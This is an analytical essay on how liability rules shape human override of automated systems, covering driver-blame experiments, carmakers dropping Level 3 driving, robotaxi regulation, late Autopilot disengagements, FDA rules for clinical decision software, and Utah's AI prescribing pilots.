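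Suppose a bank's software recommends approving half of all loan applications and refusing the other half, and a clerk makes the final decision. In this simple case, the clerk's causal responsibility is

H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z)

where Z is the final decision, Y is the software's recommendation, and H measures uncertainty in bits. Before anyone sees the recommendation, the decision is as uncertain as a coin toss, so H(Z) is one bit. If the clerk always agrees with the software, the recommendation tells us the decision for certain, no uncertainty remains, and the clerk's share is zero. If the clerk reverses one recommendation in every 100, whether it is an approval or a refusal, 0.08 bits remain and the share is 8%. At one in ten, it is 47%.

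Douer and Meyer conclude that the human's share of responsibility is often low even when people have major functions, and that a policy of keeping "humans in the loop" can therefore be misleading. A court could use their calculation of that share to question whether a clerk who changes almost nothing should carry most of the blame.

But the share measures how much influence a person has, not how good that influence is. A clerk who ignored the software and tossed a coin would score 100%, while a clerk who reversed only the one recommendation in 100 that was badly wrong would score low despite doing the job perfectly. The model also assumes that the system behaves the same way over time, and it leaves out timing, so it is of little use for studying a driver with half a second's warning.

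### Who gets the blame when both driver and car fail

Psychologists have studied blame mostly by giving people short written stories and asking them to rate those involved. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) used stories about a car with a main driver and a standby driver whose job was to correct the main driver's mistakes. Either driver could be a human or a machine, and every story ended with a pedestrian's death. Across three studies, more than 2,500 Americans recruited online rated from 0 to 100 how blameworthy each driver was and how far each had caused the death.

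In what Awad and colleagues call a bad intervention, the main driver is steering correctly, but the standby driver overrides them and swerves into the pedestrian. Participants blamed whoever swerved. In the first study, the average rating was 84 for a machine that overrode a human and 87 for a human who overrode a machine, so participants weren't generally more lenient towards machines.

In a missed intervention, the main driver heads for the pedestrian and the standby driver does nothing, so both fail. Participants blamed the human more in these cases. The second study also included cars with only one driver, which lets readers see how adding a human changes the ratings.

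| Car in a missed intervention | Rating for the human | Rating for the car or its manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car | 76 | 36 |
| Human drives, machine on standby | 73 | 49 |
| Machine drives, human on standby | 70 | 60 |
| Machine drives alone | 33 | 76 |

Adding a standby human to a self-driving car reduces the manufacturer's rating from 76 to 60 and raises the human's from 33 to 70. If a jury divided fault in proportion to these ratings, the manufacturer's share would fall from about 70% to 46%, just below the 50% at which the deployer in the earlier example began to prefer a nominal override. This is only a rough illustration, since participants rated each party separately and didn't divide fault between them.

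The difference is hard to justify from the facts of the stories. Douer and Meyer describe a measure of responsibility for a single event, based on whether the outcome would have changed if one party had acted differently. In a missed intervention, either driver alone could have saved the pedestrian, so each gets the maximum score. Participants also rated the human and the machine as equally competent, so they weren't excusing the machine for being a worse driver.

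The published version, *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), reached the same conclusion. It had almost 5,000 participants, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*. But the difference in blame disappeared in a study where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.

Awad and colleagues worry that juries will be too lenient towards manufacturers and that courts alone won't put enough pressure on them to improve their designs. They compare this to the period before the 1960s, when people blamed careless drivers for injuries in car crashes and manufacturers had little reason to make cars that protected their occupants. They credit regulation with changing this.

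### Blame for drivers who were less able to respond

The standby drivers in those stories fail to act, and participants aren't told whether the drivers could have acted in time. To test whether this matters, researchers at Delft University of Technology gave 250 people with driving licences one of five stories each about a partially automated car. The car drives itself successfully for a long time, then suddenly signals the driver to take over. The driver fails to do so and the car crashes.

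In one story the driver is paying attention. In the others, either the car's entertainment system or a wandering mind has distracted the driver for a few seconds or several minutes. Participants rated the driver's awareness and ability to take control, and how responsible the driver, the car and the manufacturer were.

Participants rated distracted drivers about 31 points lower for awareness on a 100-point scale, and they thought that less aware drivers were less able to take control. They still held distracted drivers about ten points more responsible than attentive ones, and rated the car and its manufacturer more than 50 points below the driver. Whether the driver had been using a screen or daydreaming made no significant difference, and participants did not shift blame to the manufacturer when the driver seemed less able to intervene.

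The researchers call the result a culpability gap because they think responsibility should fall when ability falls. But reduced ability isn't always an excuse. Nobody excuses a drunk driver for being less able to brake. Participants who blamed the driver for using the entertainment system could reasonably have thought that the driver had caused the inability. The argument for a gap is much stronger when the driver's mind wandered, because people don't choose to let their minds wander when a car drives itself for an hour.

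The participants hadn't been told how badly people supervise automation, and most had rarely or never driven such a car. Many reasoned that the driver had agreed to supervise and then hadn't. Someone who knew that most people lose attention might blame the manufacturer more for relying on supervision, but the experiment didn't test this.

### What happens when the human has no override

Later experiments suggest that much of the blame comes from the mere existence of a control. In *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues found that people blame a human more for an AI's mistake if the human could in theory have taken over. *The Illusion of Control*, from the American Council on Science and Health, describes one of the team's surveys, in which 454 Americans read about a fully autonomous car that injured a child. If the car had a manual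 mode, participants thought the human had played a larger part in causing the injury and found it easier to imagine the human preventing it.

This is the most direct evidence that people can be blamed when their override is only nominal. It also supports Widen's worry about passengers, who may be better off without a button.

People can still receive some blame when they have no control, though. In the study by Awad and colleagues, passengers in a self-driving car still received a rating of 33. *Not in Control, but Liable?* (Zhai, Wang and Liu, 2024) found that people hold users of driverless cars responsible because they expect users to foresee what might go wrong, not because they think users have much control. If a company removed the steering wheel, its customers could therefore still face some blame for choosing to ride.

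Other results are less favourable to manufacturers. According to the Society for Risk Analysis's *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* (2021), Peng Liu and his colleagues at Tianjin University found that people assigned more blame and wanted more compensation for the victim when the automated system had caused a crash than when the human driver had. This doesn't contradict the finding on missed interventions, because each crash in Liu's study had one clear cause. But it conflicts with the finding that people blame humans and machines equally for a bad intervention.

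Meier, Wylie and Laham studied humans and machines that acted independently of each other in *Who's to Blame?*. In three studies with 628 people, breaking a norm affected blame in the same way for both. People may therefore be harsher on humans mainly when the human supervises the machine or the machine backs up the human. If so, a manufacturer gains by making its customer a supervisor, and gains much less if the machine alone is obviously at fault.

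### Mock jurors and doctors who disagree with AI

In an experiment published in 2021, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults something closer to a legal question. Participants read about a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. An AI had recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the recommendation. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting it than for rejecting it. When it recommended non-standard care, the doctor got no similar leniency for rejecting it and giving standard care.

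In an experiment published in 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues told 652 people about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed on a scan and 682 about one who missed a cancer. They asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care to the patient, and counted "no" as siding with the patient.

| What participants learned | Voted for the patient, brain bleed | Voted for the patient, cancer |
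|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and only 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

A radiologist who disagreed with a correct AI was worse off than one who had no AI, by about 17 percentage points for the bleed and 14 for the cancer. Agreeing with an AI that was also wrong helped little, and with about 130 people in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment supports the prediction by Froomkin and colleagues that overriding software will become legally dangerous, but not the idea that following it protects a doctor.

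Telling people about false alarms helped the radiologist a great deal in the brain bleed case and much less in the cancer case. A hospital that wanted its radiologists to use their own judgment could record the AI's error rates for their lawyers to show a jury.

People blamed the drivers in the car stories for failing to override a machine, and the radiologists for overriding one. In both cases the human made the final decision, and it was wrong. Neither group of experiments includes the many cases in which someone correctly overrides a machine, because then nobody is hurt and there is no reason to sue.

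### How vignettes differ from trials

A participant in these experiments reads a few paragraphs, answers alone and loses nothing by being careless. Jurors hear evidence for days or weeks, receive instructions on the law, and have to agree on a verdict. Lawyers for the injured person can call an expert to explain why people stop paying attention, an explanation the Delft researchers left out. In a malpractice case, other experts tell the jury what a competent doctor would have done.

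Jurors may also have to make separate decisions that a blame rating doesn't capture: whether a product was defective, whether the defect caused the injury, how to divide the fault and whether to punish the company. The jury in the Card Sound Road case blamed the driver more than Tesla, much as the vignettes would suggest, but it also awarded punitive damages, which a blame rating alone wouldn't have predicted.

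Most claims settle before they reach a jury. The settlement depends on what both sides think a jury would do, so a bias among ordinary people could still affect the amount. But experienced lawyers also base their predictions on past verdicts, and few of those have involved people who had an override but no time to use it.

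## What carmakers did

Carmakers have to choose a design long before there are enough verdicts to guide them. Their choices give some evidence of how much liability matters, because a carmaker that moves from Level 2 to Level 3 or 4 takes on more of the responsibility for crashes.

Comparing Level 2 and Level 3 cars is the nearest thing to a natural experiment on the subject, but it isn't a very good one. In a good natural experiment, an outside event changes only one thing. Here, the carmaker chooses the level, and the cars differ in sensors, price and permitted speed as well as in who pays for a crash.

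### The retreat from Level 3

Mercedes began selling Drive Pilot, a Level 3 feature, in Germany in 2022 and in the United States in late 2023. American drivers could take their eyes off the road on certain motorways in California and Nevada, at up to 40 miles an hour, by day and in good weather. They needed a car with the right hardware and paid $2,500 a year for the feature, according to Dnistran in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the updated S-Class it introduced in January 2026. American buyers will instead get MB.Drive Assist Pro, which can handle city traffic but needs the driver to supervise it, WardsAuto reports.

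BMW followed within weeks. It had sold a Level 3 option on the 7 Series for about two years, usable only at up to 60 kilometres an hour and not in rain, roadworks or temperatures below 3°C. The updated 7 Series has a Level 2 system instead. Reuters' *Stellantis shelves Level 3 driver-assistance program as it downscales software ambitions* (2025) reported that Stellantis, which owns Jeep and Peugeot, had already shelved its own Level 3 system without launching it.

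Drive Pilot's replacements allow higher speeds but leave the driver responsible throughout. DeMattia reports in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* that American Mercedes drivers will be able to take their hands off the wheel on approved roads from spring 2027, at up to 85 miles an hour. That is more than twice Drive Pilot's top speed in the United States. Mercedes-Benz tells buyers in a footnote to *MB.DRIVE* (2026) that its assistance systems "do not relieve the driver of their responsibility".

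Going from Level 3 to Level 2 changes the driver's override, even though the wheel and pedals stay the same. A Level 2 driver has to notice a problem without the takeover request that a Level 3 driver could wait for. Better monitoring makes up for some of this. According to BMWBlog, the Level 2 system in BMW's iX3 won't set off at a green light if a camera finds that the driver isn't paying attention. Carmakers don't deserve all the credit for such cameras, because the UN standard for advanced Level 2 systems requires constant driver monitoring.

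Mercedes hasn't given up on Level 3. It told WardsAuto that it was moving engineers to a future version that would work at up to 81 miles an hour (130 km/h), a speed it had earlier said it wanted to reach by the end of the decade. The new cars already have much of the computing power this needs, but Mercedes would have to add backup systems for steering, braking and electrical power. A spokesman mentioned a more useful system within two or three years, but heise's *Mercedes S-Class Facelift* reports that the company has left the date open and almost certainly won't offer Level 3 in the current S-Class. All About Industries' *Mercedes-Benz is Working on Fully Autonomous Private Cars* reports that Mercedes is also testing driverless S-Class taxis in Abu Dhabi with Momenta, a Chinese company it partly owns.

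### Cost, demand or liability

None of the three companies mentioned liability when explaining its decision. BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said that "demand for this was not at a stage where we could be profitable". A Stellantis spokesperson cited limited demand, and people familiar with the programme also told Reuters about high costs and technical problems. Mercedes said Drive Pilot offered customers little benefit. It had also ended its contract with Luminar, which supplied its laser sensors, saying Luminar hadn't met the contract's requirements. Luminar later went bankrupt.

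Mercedes came closest to mentioning liability when it told WardsAuto that it had reassessed American regulation, which requires carmakers to get Level 3 systems approved state by state. But that complaint is about permits, and a carmaker could face the same trouble even if it never had to pay for a crash.

Some analysts put more weight on liability. S&P Global writes that "liability is the reason" regulators treat Level 2 and Level 3 so differently, and lists the shift in liability first among the causes of the move back to Level 2. But it also describes the first Level 3 systems as expensive, slow, available in few places and commercially unsustainable. TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) offers another explanation, which is that BMW had managed but not solved the problem of handing control back to the driver.

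A carmaker that said it feared paying for its system's crashes would frighten customers and help the next person who sued it. Carmakers that do bring up liability usually do so to advertise. Volvo's chief executive, for example, promised in 2015 that the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was driving itself. The silence of Mercedes, BMW and Stellantis is therefore weak evidence that they weren't worried about liability.

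Cost and liability are also hard to separate. Christoph Stiller, who researches self-driving cars at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, told the German news agency dpa that a car could in theory drive with cameras alone, but wouldn't be safe enough for a company to take responsibility for it. Knauth (2026) reports in *Autofahren der Zukunft* that, according to Stiller, practically all manufacturers therefore fit cameras, radar and lasers from Level 3 upwards. The lasers count as a production cost, even if a company bought them because it would be liable for crashes.

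BMW's prices help show when liability could decide whether a carmaker offers Level 3. BMWBlog gives €5,110 for the Level 3 option on the 7 Series and €1,450 for the Level 2 system on the iX3, so Level 3 brought in €3,660 more per car. The remaining figures are hypothetical. If the extra hardware costs €3,000, BMW has €660 left per car. If one car in 10,000 causes a €2 million accident that BMW must pay for, expected claims are €200 per car. Development costs €100 million regardless of how many people buy the option.

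| Buyers | Development cost per car | Profit per car if the driver pays for accidents | Profit per car if BMW pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | €5,000 | −€4,340 | −€4,540 |
| 200,000 | €500 | €160 | −€40 |
| 1,000,000 | €100 | €560 | €360 |

The option loses money with 20,000 buyers and makes money with a million under any liability rule, so the rule affects whether it is profitable only at volumes in between. Drive Pilot and BMW's system were options on luxury cars that few customers chose, so their sales were probably much closer to the 20,000 case. On these assumptions the companies' own explanation is believable, but liability would matter more if Level 3 became cheap enough for ordinary cars.

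BMW and Mercedes dropped Level 3 in Germany too, although the country has had a law on handovers since 2017 and approved Drive Pilot at 95 kilometres an hour at the end of 2024. This weakens the argument that clear rules would have saved the feature. According to heise's *Autonomous Driving*, BMW gave the same reasons as elsewhere, limited benefit and a lack of demand. Supporters of clear rules can fairly answer that one country is a small market for an expensive system. S&P Global notes that only a few countries have written the UN standard for faster Level 3 driving into their own law.

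The companies' internal accounts would be better evidence. If a carmaker had set aside more money per car for claims than it spent on lasers and backup brakes, the liability explanation would look much stronger. Outsiders could also watch when carmakers return to Level 3. A return after sensor prices fell, with no change in the law, would suggest that cost had been the obstacle, while a return after the law changed, with prices steady, would suggest liability or at least uncertainty about it.

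Mercedes's robotaxi plans are evidence against the idea that it simply fears liability, because a company that runs a car with no driver has even fewer people to share the blame with. The plans fit better with a dislike of handing control back to a human. A robotaxi never needs an inattentive passenger to take over the driving. It can also earn fares all day to pay for its sensors.

### Robotaxis with no steering wheel

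On 3 September 2026, Tesla began offering rides in Austin, Texas, in the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel or pedals. The Texas Tribune (2026) wrote that passengers have no way to take control in an emergency. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, opened an inquiry the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) estimates that the inquiry covers 1,000 vehicles.

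American carmakers certify their own cars as meeting federal safety standards, and NHTSA can check afterwards. Some of those standards assume a human driver and require, for example, a brake worked by hand or foot. A company whose car doesn't comply can ask for an exemption, but it must show that the car is at least as safe overall, and it may sell only 2,500 such vehicles a year, according to WardsAuto. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wants to build millions of Cybercabs. Tesla therefore argues that the car complies and needs no exemption, as Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) explains. NHTSA wants to know whether Tesla concluded this by deciding that some standards don't apply to self-driving cars.

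Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, had also self-certified a vehicle without a steering wheel in July 2022, and NHTSA opened an investigation in March 2023. Zoox accepted an exemption and agreed to stop saying that the vehicle met the standards, according to Gear Live (2026). Tesla had until 30 October to answer NHTSA's questions under oath. It answered, but Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, found that the public version of its reply contained no information.

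The rules are moving in Tesla's direction. In 2022 NHTSA adapted its crash-protection standards to vehicles without driving controls. NHTSA says it has since begun work on eight more changes, covering matters such as brake pedals, wipers and mirrors, but that the existing standards apply until it finishes. The brake-pedal change was still only a proposal in the summer. (A car needs no permission to leave out the other pedal, since NHTSA told Cannon (2026), in *DOT ready to put the brakes on brake pedal requirement*, that no federal standard requires an accelerator.)

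The brake-pedal proposal would give companies a reason to remove every manual control. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, it would apply only to vehicles that no human is ever meant to drive. A self-driving car that keeps manual controls would still have to meet all the existing requirements. Giving passengers a single emergency brake might therefore subject a car to rules it would otherwise avoid. The proposal doesn't address who pays for accidents, but it could push designs in the same direction as the liability rules that lead firms to remove controls.

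Tesla publicly justifies the Cybercab in terms of scale, and neither Tesla nor NHTSA presents the lack of a steering wheel as a response to liability. That explanation would be odd, because a steering wheel lets a carmaker blame a driver only if someone has agreed to drive, and a taxi passenger hasn't. Removing the wheel from a robotaxi therefore gives up very little protection from liability. It also saves the cost of the parts and stops passengers from grabbing the wheel.

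Private sales of the Cybercab will be a better test of how much Tesla values being able to blame the driver. Tesla aims to deliver the first ones to customers by the end of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026). The owner of any other Tesla has to supervise it and may take most of the blame for a crash, as George McGee did in Florida, but a Cybercab's owner can't supervise the car. If Tesla sells many Cybercabs at an ordinary price, having a driver to blame can't matter much to it, unless it expects courts to hold owners liable just for owning the car.

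### Staff who advise the car

Most robotaxi companies still use human operators, but have moved them from the car to an office and given them less to do. SAE International distinguishes remote driving, in which a distant person steers or brakes in real time, from remote assistance, in which the person gives a driverless vehicle information or advice when it meets something it can't manage.

Waymo says its staff only assist. If cones block a lane, the car can send pictures to a worker and ask whether the lane is closed or which way around looks best. The car then decides what to do with the worker's answer. This is what Chiodo and colleagues call an involved interaction, but the worker isn't a safeguard against sudden danger, such as a child running into the road, when the car has to brake by itself.

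This division of work has a good technical reason. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers 14 metres a second, so a half-second delay in sending the video and the reply would let it travel seven metres, not counting the time the remote driver needs to think. Advice is less urgent and can come from far away. Waymo told a US Senate committee in February 2026 that some of its remote staff were in the Philippines.

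Having remote workers advise the car rather than drive it also has legal advantages. A remote driver might need a licence, and a court would see them much like any other driver, while an adviser looks more like a passenger reading the map. But a company gains little by blaming an adviser it employs, and advisers can still make mistakes. In January 2024 a Waymo car in San Francisco went through a red light after a remote worker gave it the wrong instruction, and a moped rider fell while trying to avoid the car.

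Where companies put staff inside the car seems to depend more on permits than on liability. When Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, using ordinary Model Y cars, it put an employee in the front passenger seat. This person could stop the car but could not easily reach the wheel or pedals. A few weeks later, Tesla started a similar service around San Francisco with an employee in the driver's seat.

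At the time, Texas didn't require a state permit for driverless cars. California did, and it had given Tesla permission only to test with a driver. Both states divide fault between the parties and hold employers liable for their employees, so the liability rules would have given Tesla much the same incentives in each state. The employee in California had a far better override because a regulator required a driver.

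Tesla also changed its practice within Texas. In September 2025 it moved the Austin employees to the driver's seat for trips on motorways, where a car that stops can cause a serious crash. In January 2026 it began offering some rides with no Tesla employee on board. Liability does not easily explain these changes, because it was much the same in Austin throughout. Growing confidence in the software and the cost of wages are more likely reasons, though greater confidence would also lower the damages Tesla expects to pay.

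### Systems that switch off just before impact

The most serious accusation against carmakers is that their systems switch off just before a crash so that the human is officially driving when it happens. It rests largely on the 16 Autopilot crashes that Crootof and colleagues cite, in which Teslas hit emergency or roadworks vehicles. NHTSA's June 2022 analysis found that Autopilot had given up control, on average, less than a second before impact.

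NHTSA also found in the same analysis that the cars' collision warnings went off in most of the crashes and that automatic emergency braking came on in about half. In the crashes with video, a driver could have seen the scene ahead for an average of eight seconds before impact. In the 11 crashes for which NHTSA had detailed data, no driver tried to avoid the collision between five and two seconds before it.

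An attentive person could have seen the fire engine or the flashing lights about seven seconds before Autopilot disengaged. Tesla could cite this as proof that the drivers had plenty of time, and its critics as proof that Autopilot kept going towards a hazard it should have recognised. Both would be right, regardless of what happened in the last second.

Switching the system off just before a crash doesn't hide the crash from the regulator. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. A car doing 25 metres a second covers 750 metres in that time. Tesla counts a crash in its safety statistics if Autopilot was on within the last five seconds before impact. A long window includes some crashes that the system had nothing to do with, such as one in which the driver switched it off, drove normally for 20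 seconds and then hit something, but this is a minor drawback for a regulator looking for patterns.

A reporting window determines only which crashes are counted in the statistics. A company can report a crash to NHTSA and still tell a jury that the driver was in control when it happened. This argument doesn't always work. In the Card Sound Road case, the jury put a third of the fault on Tesla even though Autopilot had switched off just before impact.

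A system may switch off late for innocent reasons, such as reaching the limit of what it can handle. Drivers who finally look up usually brake or steer sharply, and either can switch the system off. The Xiaomi driver in Anhui took over by steering. A lane-keeping function may also stop when emergency braking starts, in which case the log records that automation has ended while the car is still braking automatically to protect its occupants.

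Crash investigators would find many last-second disengagements even if every engineer had been trying to avoid them, because they mostly see cases where the system recognised an obstacle late or not at all. If a system recognises a stopped lorry six seconds away, it brakes or warns the driver, and usually nobody investigates.

To show intent, someone would need a design document, or software that disengaged because it predicted a crash when it could still have braked. It would also help to compare disengagements before crashes with those before near misses that had a similar warning time. If the system disengaged much more readily when a crash was unavoidable, the company would need to explain why.

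If courts ask only who was in control at the moment of impact, a carmaker benefits from a late disengagement even if it was unintended, and has less reason to spend money on making the system disengage earlier. A liability rule could instead consider whether the system was engaged within a set period before the crash, as NHTSA's reporting rule does. Widen and Koopman's ten-second grace period comes close to this.

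### China's draft traffic law

China may soon have to decide the same question. Its draft traffic law, which had a first reading in the national legislature on 25 August 2026, would hold the manufacturer or importer responsible for violations while automated driving is active. 武 (2026) reports in *自动驾驶首次被写入法律* that regulators still have to clarify some cases, including when a system leaves automated mode moments before an accident.

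Chinese bills usually go through three readings, so the draft's wording may change. Its main rule, as reported, covers traffic violations such as speeding or going through a red light, which is narrower than some reports suggest. *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law* (Huang, 2026), for example, presents the draft as also dealing with responsibility for crashes. Who compensates an injured person is a separate matter, although a finding that the car broke a traffic rule would probably weigh heavily against its manufacturer.

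Under this rule, responsibility depends on whether the system was active when the violation happened. If a car speeds for ten minutes and then hands over, the manufacturer is responsible for the speeding because the system was on. If the car hands over one second before a junction and goes through a red light, the driver was formally in charge when the car crossed the stop line. Without some kind of transition period, a manufacturer could avoid the red-light penalty by handing over late. Regulators could instead treat the late handover as the manufacturer's failure, which would give the manufacturer a reason to hand over earlier or to stop the car.

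China's draft law could also help show whether carmakers retreated from Level 3 because of liability itself or because of uncertainty about it. Until recently, carmakers in China were cautious about selling Level 3 because no national law settled who was responsible. The government approved the first two Level 3 models in December 2025, for use in parts of Beijing and Chongqing. The law would make manufacturers liable for more than before, so if many more models follow once it passes, uncertainty will look like the bigger obstacle. But a compulsory national safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 cars takes effect on 1 July 2027, and a rush of new models after that date could be a response to either change.

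Carmakers could also avoid the new rule by staying at Level 2, where drivers would remain responsible for every violation under the draft. About 65% of new electric and plug-in hybrid passenger cars in China already have Level 2 assistance.

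## What happened in medical software

A carmaker can stay outside the rules for automated driving by keeping a driver in charge. American developers of medical software have a similar option, because Congress exempted some programs from device regulation if a clinician can review their advice.

### When software doesn't count as a medical device

A developer often needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a medical device, and getting it takes time and money. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes software that meets four conditions from the legal definition of a device. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. It must display or analyse medical information, and it must advise a health professional. It must also let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations,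 so that the professional is not meant to rely primarily on the software, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

Under the first condition, a program that reads scans counts as a device no matter how carefully a radiologist checks its output. The exemption mainly helps software that works from patients' records.

An effective override requires time as well as information, but the last condition covers only information. A hospital could buy exempt software and give its doctors ten seconds to consider each recommendation. Crootof and colleagues also point out that the condition depends on what the designer intends, even though the system may work perfectly well without a human.

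The FDA went further in its 2022 guidance and turned the condition into something close to a specification for the screen. It recommended that developers describe in plain language what the software is for, which data it uses, how it reaches a recommendation and how well it performed in testing. The software should also point out missing or unusual patient data. The FDA treated software for time-critical decisions as a device because a clinician in an emergency doesn't have time to review the reasoning. It also treated software that gave one specific diagnosis or treatment as a device, partly because of automation bias. Covington reports that critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that some of these conditions had no basis in the statute.

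The FDA replaced this guidance on 6 January 2026. The agency will now ease enforcement for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). Software can still come under FDA oversight if its use is time-critical, according to JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*. The FDA's commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The agency didn't ask for public comment first. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) call this unusual for changes of this size.

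The change could affect how much a doctor gets to decide. Suppose a program helps her choose an antibiotic. Under the 2022 guidance, its developer had a reason to show her several drugs with the arguments for each. That gave her a real choice if the drugs were close alternatives, but a developer could have padded the list with drugs no doctor would pick. Now the developer may be able to show one drug and a button to accept it. She loses little if only one drug makes sense, but she has to think of any good alternatives herself.

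### Sepsis Watch

Duke University's Sepsis Watch is an example of what a developer might build to keep a human in charge. Its team worked with regulators to fit the exemption. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can kill within hours. From November 2018, the software estimated the risk of sepsis for each patient in Duke's emergency department. Nurses watched a dashboard of high-risk patients, checked the patients' records and telephoned the doctor, who decided on treatment. The team also gave clinicians a one-page label describing the model's purpose, inputs, accuracy and limits, much as the FDA later recommended.

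This override looks effective because the nurses had time set aside for it and the doctor could examine the patient. Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied the project and found that the tool depended on the nurses' skill in deciding when to call and how to persuade a busy doctor.

However, the exemption doesn't fully explain the design. Staff at Duke had mostly ignored alerts from an earlier warning system, so the team had a practical reason to have a nurse make a phone call. It is also doubtful whether anyone could review the basis for a warning, because the model was a neural network that didn't show how it reached a patient's score. A nurse could check the patient's record but not how the software had used it. The FDA's 2022 guidance listed software that raises an alarm for sepsis as an example of a device, so on that later reading, the exemption Duke had designed around probably didn't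 cover its system.

### A diagnosis without a doctor

IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, is software that screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. It was the first device the FDA authorised to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image, according to Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes and upload the pictures. If the pictures are good enough, the software recommends either seeing an eye specialist or coming back for screening in 12 months.

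The FDA authorised the software in April 2018 after a trial with 900 patients. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that it detected 87.2% of the patients with the disease and cleared 90.7% of those without it. If 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, the software will find about 87 of them, miss about 13, and send about 84 healthy people to a specialist.

The specialist can correct those 84 false alarms. Nobody checks the 13 missed cases until the next screening, and most primary-care doctors couldn't find them in the images. Blaming the primary-care doctor for a missed case would make her a moral crumple zone.

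The developer accepts contractual liability, an arrangement that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional. Imaging Technology News reports that the developer has bought insurance to cover injuries to patients. Slides by the device's inventor, Michael Abràmoff, published by CalTRC (2024), assign both the decision and the liability to the clinician when AI only assists. The American Medical Association said in 2019 that developers of autonomous AI should accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses.

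The clinic is still responsible for its own mistakes, such as photographing the wrong patient or forgetting to send a referral. Saenz, Harned and colleagues, including Abràmoff, note in *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* (2023) that developers can also negotiate a cap on what they owe a hospital, or make the hospital cover harm caused by its own staff. A patient may still have to prove that the developer was negligent.

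The risk is fairly easy to insure because the disease usually develops slowly and patients come back every year. If one missed case in 1,000 led to a payment of $400,000, claims would cost about $5 per examination. A program that cleared brain scans without a radiologist would be harder to insure, since a patient with a missed bleed might die the same day.

### Why few developers followed

By 2024 the FDA had cleared three AI devices for diabetic retinopathy, according to *Novel Approaches for Early Detection of Retinal Diseases Using Artificial Intelligence*, but autonomous diagnosis hadn't spread far into other specialties. The European Union has approved ChestLink, which reports on normal chest X-rays by itself. *Evaluating commercial multimodal AI for diabetic eye screening* cites the effort and risk of designing and validating autonomous systems as reasons others didn't quickly follow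 the autonomous eye exam.

Payment matters too. Saenz and colleagues report that Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, agreed in 2020 to pay for the autonomous eye exam, and commercial insurers followed. Without a payment code, a clinic would have had to pay for each exam itself.

Crootof and colleagues think that the chance to leave malpractice risk with the doctor also discourages developers from offering an autonomous diagnosis. This is plausible, but keeping a doctor involved also lets a developer offer a less accurate product and use existing payment arrangements. Because developers have all of these reasons to keep the doctor, the small number of autonomous devices doesn't show how much liability contributed. Liability isn't an absolute barrier, though, since the developer of IDx-DR found an insurer.

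### AI that renews prescriptions

Utah is testing whether AI can prescribe without a doctor. The state can temporarily waive some of its rules for companies that test AI under supervision. In January 2026, the company Doctronic began renewing prescriptions there for about 190 common drugs. Its chatbot verifies the patient's identity and existing prescription, asks about side effects and other medicines, and then either approves the renewal or refers the patient to a doctor.

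The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) reduces the doctor's role in steps. Nolla Health, which began a pilot in September 2026, goes further by issuing first-time prescriptions for acne creams, though its software can choose only from approved treatments. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a similar stepwise reduction in the doctor's role.

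| Pilot | Doctor approves before the prescription goes out | Doctor reviews every prescription afterwards | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals, monthly |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | Next 500 patients | A weekly sample |

(Doctronic's founders described a stricter first step to Fortune (2026), with 250 reviews for each category of medication.)

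The early reviews can catch common mistakes, but they are too few to reliably catch rare ones. If the AI makes a dangerous mistake with one patient in 1,000, there is a 78% chance that none of Doctronic's first 250 patients is affected. For Nolla's first 100, the chance is 90%. A doctor who reviews a prescription a day later can still protect the patient by calling in time. Once doctors see only a tenth of the renewals, they can notice a pattern of mistakes, but they will not have reviewed the renewals of nine in ten affected patients.

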